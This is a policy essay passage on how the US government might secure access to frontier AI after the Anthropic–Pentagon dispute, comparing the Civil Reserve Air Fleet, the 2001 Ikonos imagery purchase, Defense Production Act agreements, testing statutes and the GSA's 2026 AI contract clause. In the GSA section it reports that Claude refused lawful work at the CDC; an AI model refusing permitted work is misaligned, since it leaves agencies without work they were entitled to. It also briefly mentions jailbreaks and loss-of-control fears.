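Anthropic's July 2025 agreement with the Pentagon was a prototype OTA, and the military was using Claude before the company signed it, so slow buying can't explain their dispute. Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon, was also acting director of DIU, the office responsible for bringing in commercial technology quickly. He held that post from August 2025 until West took over on March 2, 2026, according to the law firm Spencer Fane. He finished his memorandum calling Anthropic a supply-chain risk the same day.

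When the government buys commercial software under the standard rules, it generally accepts the maker's usual license unless the license conflicts with federal law or the government's needs. An OTA has no such default, so the negotiators have to decide whether the maker's usage policy applies and who can change it. Some OTAs also let the company withdraw without the government's consent, which standard contracts generally don't. That makes the deal more attractive to a company with many other customers, but worse for a commander who depends on the product.

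Buying quickly can postpone disputes over how a technology may be used until they are harder to resolve. The Pentagon accepted Anthropic's two exclusions for about two years before demanding their removal, and by then Claude was part of classified work. West told Congress that "rapid contracting alone is insufficient." He listed security approvals, access to classified systems and testing as obstacles, but did not mention disagreements over use.

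Earlier buying would have helped most with the airplane. Regular Army orders from 1905 would have supported more manufacturers and given officers some experience of what they needed, although the Wrights and Curtiss would still have fought over the patents. The Navy bought radio sets early, but Josephus Daniels still wanted the stations. With encryption, and again with Fable 5 in June 2026, buying copies would not have helped with the government's main aim, which was to control what other people could use.

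## Agreeing on government access to AI before a crisis

When the Pentagon and Anthropic clashed over how the military could use Claude, the model was already part of classified work, so a split was bound to hurt both. The US military and the airlines settled a similar problem decades ago by agreeing in advance which aircraft the military could call up, in what kind of emergency, and what the airlines would get in return.

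### Reserve fleets

In the Civil Reserve Air Fleet (CRAF), airlines pledge aircraft and crews for emergencies, and the military gives them business in peacetime. The Defense and Commerce departments set it up in December 1951, after the improvised use of commercial aircraft in the Berlin Airlift, according to The War Zone's *What The Civil Reserve Air Fleet Is*. Airlines join voluntarily, but members can't easily back out when they are called on in an emergency.

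Air Mobility Command's *Civil Reserve Air Fleet*, an official fact sheet, describes three stages. Stage I is for minor regional crises and disaster relief, Stage II for a major war, and Stage III for national mobilization. The head of US Transportation Command can activate a stage with the defense secretary's approval, but the Defense Department considers this only when volunteers can't meet the need. The airlines then have 24 to 72 hours to get aircraft and crews ready. They keep control of their aircraft throughout and can refuse a mission because of operational risk.

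By late 2025 the military had activated the fleet only three times, for the Gulf War in 1990, the invasion of Iraq in 2003 and the evacuation from Afghanistan in 2021. The 2021 activation used 18 of the 450 aircraft then enrolled. Those 18 carried evacuees onward from safer places and did not fly into Kabul.

Volunteers have usually been enough. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, officials gave the airlines classified briefings and asked for help, and five companies volunteered. They were landing five or six freighters a day in Poland, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Still Delivering … After All These Years* (2024). The program's manager said officials try to avoid activations because they don't want to disrupt the airlines' business needlessly.

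The airlines join for the peacetime work. GovConWire's *TRANSCOM Awards $4B in International Charter Airlift Services Contract* reports that 30 companies won places on a charter contract worth up to $4 billion. To qualify for international work in January 2023, an airline had to pledge at least 40 percent of its eligible passenger aircraft and 15 percent of its eligible cargo aircraft, with four crews for each aircraft, according to an older edition of Air Mobility Command's *Civil Reserve Air Fleet*. A record 29 airlines were under contract in October 2024, the head of Transportation Command told Congress (Reed, 2026, *Statement of General Randall Reed*). The reserve still depends on which aircraft airlines can buy for their own business. In November 2026 the Air Force's mobility chief warned that a shortage of new wide-body aircraft could weaken the reserve, Aviation Week reported.

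The Space Force has been working on a similar reserve of commercial satellite services since 2022. In March 2025 it started a pilot with four companies that track objects in orbit, using 90-day contracts worth a total of $1.1 million, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Force’s Commercial Reserve Fleet Moves Out of Pilot Phase*. In January 2026 officials planned to sign the first contracts by September that would let them activate services in a crisis, according to DefenseScoop's *Space Force advances towards operationalizing commercial reserve fleet in 2026*.

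Two questions have been hard to settle: who pays if an enemy damages a company's satellites because they are helping the US military, and whether the Pentagon can order a company to stop serving some of its other customers. Breaking Defense's *First Space Force civil reserve pilot contracts* (2025) reported that officials were still negotiating with industry over that power and over when military users would get priority. Some companies worry that such an order would conflict with contracts they have already signed.

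### Buying the Ikonos images

The government can also wait for a crisis and then pay for what it needs. In 2001 Space Imaging, a Colorado company, owned Ikonos, the only commercial satellite that could take pictures at one-meter resolution. The company's license gave the government "shutter control," the power to censor the satellite's images in wartime. A broadcast news association had said it would challenge this power in court the first time the government used it.

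The National Imagery and Mapping Agency (NIMA), part of the Defense Department, bought the images instead. The agreement took effect on October 7, the day the United States began bombing Afghanistan, and gave NIMA exclusive rights to every Ikonos image of the region. *For Their Eyes Only* (Patterson 2001) puts the price at $1.9 million a month for exclusivity, plus $20 per square kilometer of imagery, with a minimum order of 10,000 square kilometers. Afghanistan covers about 650,000 square kilometers, so one complete set of images would have added about $13 million to the monthly fee.

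The military had better satellites of its own, but an intelligence expert quoted by UPI (2001) said the purchase increased the imagery available to the Pentagon by about 15 percent. The Ikonos pictures were unclassified, so NIMA could share them with coalition partners and aid groups, according to AFCEA's *Commercial Imagery Aids Afghanistan Operations*. A Pentagon spokesman said the deal also kept the images from the Taliban.

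It also kept them from reporters. Simpson, in *Coverage of Terrorism*, calls this "preclusive buying," or buying something to stop others from having it, and reports critics' complaint that the Pentagon had sidestepped its own rules on shutter control. The complaint seems fair, because the government got most of what a shutter-control order would have given it without having to defend the order in court. Space Imaging did sell willingly, and its chief executive said the company had started the discussions, but the people who lost access were not a party to the deal.

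NIMA let the contract expire on December 5 and decided the next month not to renew it, according to *News briefs* (2002). By then a competitor had launched a satellite that took sharper images. NIMA later signed a five-year contract with Space Imaging for images of the whole world, worth at least $120 million over the first three years, with a ceiling of $500 million, SpaceNews reported.

That later contract is the better precedent for AI. Exclusivity was cheap in 2001 because NIMA needed only one seller's pictures of one region for two months. Several companies sell frontier models to customers worldwide, and buying out those customers would cost billions. Guaranteeing a minimum payment in return for reliable access would cost much less.

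### What a reserve contract for AI might contain

The table uses invented numbers to apply the three stages of the airline reserve to a hypothetical company that runs 200,000 AI chips.

| Term | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity | 4,000 chips in Stage I, 10,000 in Stage II and 30,000 in Stage III, within 48 hours | Other customers know how much service they could lose |
| Model versions | Each version stays available for 12 months, with 30 days' notice of any new restriction in its successor | Troops don't lose a tested tool during an operation |
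| Permitted uses | A written list of uses and exclusions; the company may also decline tasks that its tests show the model does unreliably | Both sides know the limits before they depend on each other |
| Disputes | A named official decides immediately, and an arbitrator reviews the decision within 14 days | A commander doesn't have to phone the company |
| Price | $20 million a year, plus $3 per chip per hour after activation | The company gets paid for keeping capacity ready |
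| Trigger | A written order from the defense secretary that names the crisis, with notice to Congress | Ordinary impatience doesn't count as an emergency |
| End date | Each activation ends after 60 days unless renewed; the contract lasts two years, with a 180-day handover | Neither side is trapped |

Under these terms, 30 days of Stage II would cost 10,000 × 24 × 30 × $3, or $21.6 million, on top of the annual fee.

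The annual fee matters because the government's ordinary AI purchases may not be enough to persuade a company to hold chips in reserve. In October 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for civilian agencies, announced a 40 percent discount on use of Claude with no minimum purchase (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*). The deal makes it cheaper for agencies to try the model but gives Anthropic no reason to reserve chips. Even Anthropic's Pentagon agreement was small compared with the money the company raises from investors, while charter airlines depend far more on military business.

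Permitted uses would be the hardest part to negotiate. An airline can refuse a flight because it is too dangerous, and Anthropic objected on similar grounds when it said Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. But its objection to mass surveillance was about what the government would do with a tool that worked, which nothing in the airline reserve covers. Negotiating early would not have made the two sides agree about surveillance, but it would have let the Pentagon go to another supplier before Claude became hard to replace.

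### Voluntary agreements

Voluntary agreements under the Defense Production Act give competitors an antitrust defense when they plan together. The best working examples are in shipping. Reed told Congress that the Voluntary Intermodal Sealift Agreement provides over 95 percent of the ocean shipping capacity needed to keep forces supplied with dry cargo in wartime. A parallel agreement covers 18 tankers.

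AI companies could use an agreement like this to plan how to cover for one another if an attack disabled one company's data centers, or to warn one another about serious jailbreaks. The antitrust defense would help because the companies would be discussing capacity and possibly delaying products together, which competitors normally shouldn't do.

The largest companies could write terms that suit themselves and leave smaller ones out. The Act provides some protection by requiring the attorney general to find first that no less anticompetitive arrangement would serve the purpose, and by allowing antitrust officials to attend the meetings. Because every member has to consent, an agreement also can't do much about a dispute like the one between Anthropic and the Pentagon. It is better suited to problems that the companies and the government both want to solve.

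### A testing law with published criteria

The administration's 2026 review framework is nominally voluntary, and its threshold is secret. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called it an involuntary licensing regime whose requirements nobody knew, including the administration. Congress could replace the framework with a statute that gives companies public rules. The statute would define which models need testing, name the agency that tests them, set a deadline for the agency's decision and let developers appeal.

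Dario Amodei has called for a power to block dangerous models, which would need a law of this kind. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill for mandatory testing by the Department of Energy. Developers that released an advanced model without taking part would face fines of at least $1 million a day.

A statute soon becomes outdated in a field that changes every few months. A list of dangerous capabilities written into law in 2023 might have omitted much of what Mythos could do three years later. Congress could instead write the procedure into law and let the agency update the tests, as it does for many other technical subjects.

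The effect on competition is harder to deal with. Mandatory testing costs a start-up proportionately more than it costs OpenAI, and established companies tend to have more influence over the regulator. A high threshold would exempt most small developers, but it would also exempt a cheap but dangerous model. Even so, a published rule seems better than the present arrangement, under which small developers can't find out what officials expect.

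### More expertise inside government

Any of these arrangements requires officials who can judge a model for themselves. Mahmood (2026) argues in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* that federal pay makes them very hard to hire. Most federal salaries are capped at $195,200, while the median software engineer at a leading AI company earns more than $500,000. Mahmood wrote the paper for the America First Policy Institute, which backed the Pentagon against Anthropic in court.

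He proposes several remedies:

- Congress would put $50 million into the US Tech Force, a program that places 1,000 technologists in agencies for one or two years. The money would cover a third of their salaries, which implies average pay of about $150,000.
- A part-time reserve would let people work for the government for up to 130 days a year without leaving their companies.
- Agencies could each hire up to 20 AI experts outside the normal hiring and pay rules.
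- Congress would establish CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, in law and increase its funding, so that a new administration could not easily redirect or close it.

A part-time reservist might help the Pentagon choose between AI models while working for a company that makes one of them and owning shares in it. Federal conflict-of-interest law covers part-time officials too, so reservists would have to stay out of decisions that affected their employers. But because the field has so few leading companies, that could exclude them from the work the government most needs them to do.

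Better staff would help more with technical questions than with political ones, and only if officials want expert advice before they decide. In June 2026, CAISI had people who could test Fable's safeguards, but the Commerce Department has never shown that it relied on their work when it ordered Anthropic to restrict the model.

### Allied and centralized projects

Some proposals would change who builds the most advanced AI. Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill of Forethought, a research group, suggested in 2025 that the United States and its allies could learn from Intelsat, the international organization that built the first global network of communications satellites. Governments founded it in 1964. The United States took part through Comsat, a private company that Congress had created for the purpose, and each member's vote depended on its investment. The American share was about 61 percent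 at first and fell as more countries joined.

An AI version might let allied governments and companies jointly pay for computing centers and share access to the models. It would also give allies agreed rights to American models. They had no such rights in June 2026, when an export order cut off every foreign user of Fable at once.

Intelsat had an easier start than an AI partnership would. In 1964 there was no satellite communications industry to absorb, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI already have investors, customers and competing plans. Even so, Intelsat's members took until 1971 to agree on permanent terms. An AI partnership could begin more modestly, with rules on which allied organizations get early access. The quarrel over the overseas companies on Anthropic's list for Mythos suggests that even this would take some negotiating.

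A single national project would go much further. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop artificial general intelligence. It proposed long-term government contracts with leading AI and data-center companies, and a Pentagon DX rating for AI supplies, the highest priority under the Defense Production Act. Leopold Aschenbrenner's warning about Chinese spies is also an argument for a national project.

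Barnett and Scher fear that a national project would lead to an arms race and loss of control. It would also put the most powerful models in the hands of one small group of officials, with no rival American developer to expose mistakes or refuse an order. Supporters reply that China may race whatever the United States does, and that a single well-guarded site is easier to defend than several companies. The security argument has some force, but the government could require strong security at private laboratories, and pay for some of it, without merging them.

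### The draft AI clause

While these proposals were circulating, the government tried to settle the permitted uses of AI through its purchasing rules. In March 2026 the GSA released a draft clause (*Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, 2026) that contracting officers would have to put in every GSA contract for AI. It would require suppliers to license their systems for any lawful government purpose and bar the systems from refusing a request because of the supplier's "discretionary policies." The Pentagon had demanded roughly the same terms from Anthropic.

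An agency can reasonably object to paying for a tool that refuses lawful work, as the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found Claude did. But a safeguard that blocks help with a cyberattack is also a discretionary policy if no law requires it. EFF, a digital rights group, and three other organizations filed comments arguing that the clause would make AI tools less safe and make it easier for agencies to misuse personal data. EFF wanted the GSA to start over.

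Industry objected too, and on June 17 the GSA published a much-changed version. According to the law firm PilieroMazza, it applied only to GSA contracts in which a large language model would process government data, but it gave those contractors more detailed duties. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists several concessions, including protection for trade secrets and a chance to fix a problem before the government ends the contract.

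Comments on the revised GSA AI clause closed on August 3. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that still had serious complaints, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). They feared the clause could exclude open-source AI and disliked its "unbiased AI principles," part of the administration's campaign against what it considers ideological bias in models.

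The GSA issued the clause around October 1 as a deviation, which lets agencies depart from existing regulation before formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The clause took effect on October 19 with some of the changes that industry groups had requested (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). Some commenters on the drafts were relieved but still worried about how the clause would work in practice (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*).

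A purchasing clause is a weak way to settle what the government may do with AI, whatever its wording on refusals. It applies only to the contracts that contain it, and the agency that wrote it can replace it with another deviation.

### Contracts or Congress

Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, argues in *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026) that the government has been making policy on surveillance and autonomous weapons through private contracts, which were never meant for that purpose. A contract binds only the parties that sign it, and the public often can't read it. She wants Congress and the courts to decide these issues instead.

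OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon shows the problem. Within days of announcing it, the company added a sentence barring the Pentagon from "intentionally" using its system for domestic surveillance of Americans. The change followed a public backlash, including a boycott and an open letter from employees of OpenAI and Google. Tillipman points out that "intentionally" might still allow surveillance that is a by-product of another task. The added sentence also begins with "consistent with applicable laws," and in practice the Pentagon decides what those laws allow.

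A company that thinks the Pentagon has broken such a promise has few good options. Under a standard contract, it must usually keep working and claim money afterwards. Under an OTA, it has whatever remedy it negotiated. It may be able to end the agreement, but by then the Pentagon will have used the model in the way the company wanted to prevent.

Technical controls may work better, since they can stop a use as it happens. OpenAI says it runs its own safeguards on the Pentagon's system and can update them. But it has also promised the Pentagon all lawful uses, and Tillipman asks which term takes precedence if a safeguard blocks something lawful. A company that insists on its safeguards can also lose the work to a less demanding rival. Sam Altman told staff that at least one competitor would offer to do whatever the Pentagon wanted.

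A statute would remove that pressure, because the same limits would apply to the government whichever model it used. It would also answer the Pentagon's complaint that Anthropic was making decisions that belong to elected leaders. But Congress may take years to act, or never do so, and the military is using these models now. It is probably best to let contracts deal with reliability, which changes with every version of a model, and to have Congress decide what the government may do to its own citizens.

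Congress has done a little of this. The defense authorization act for fiscal 2024 requires the Pentagon to tell Congress within 30 days of changing its directive on autonomous weapons. The act for fiscal 2025 requires regular reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons through 2029. It also declares a policy that AI should not weaken the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires human action. None of these provisions forbids a weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself.

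In April 2024, before Amodei raised his concern about surveillance with the Pentagon, the House passed a bill that would have partly addressed it. The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which passed 219 to 199 but did not become law, would have stopped intelligence and law enforcement agencies from buying personal records that they would otherwise need a court order to obtain. The government would then have had many fewer of those records to analyze with AI.
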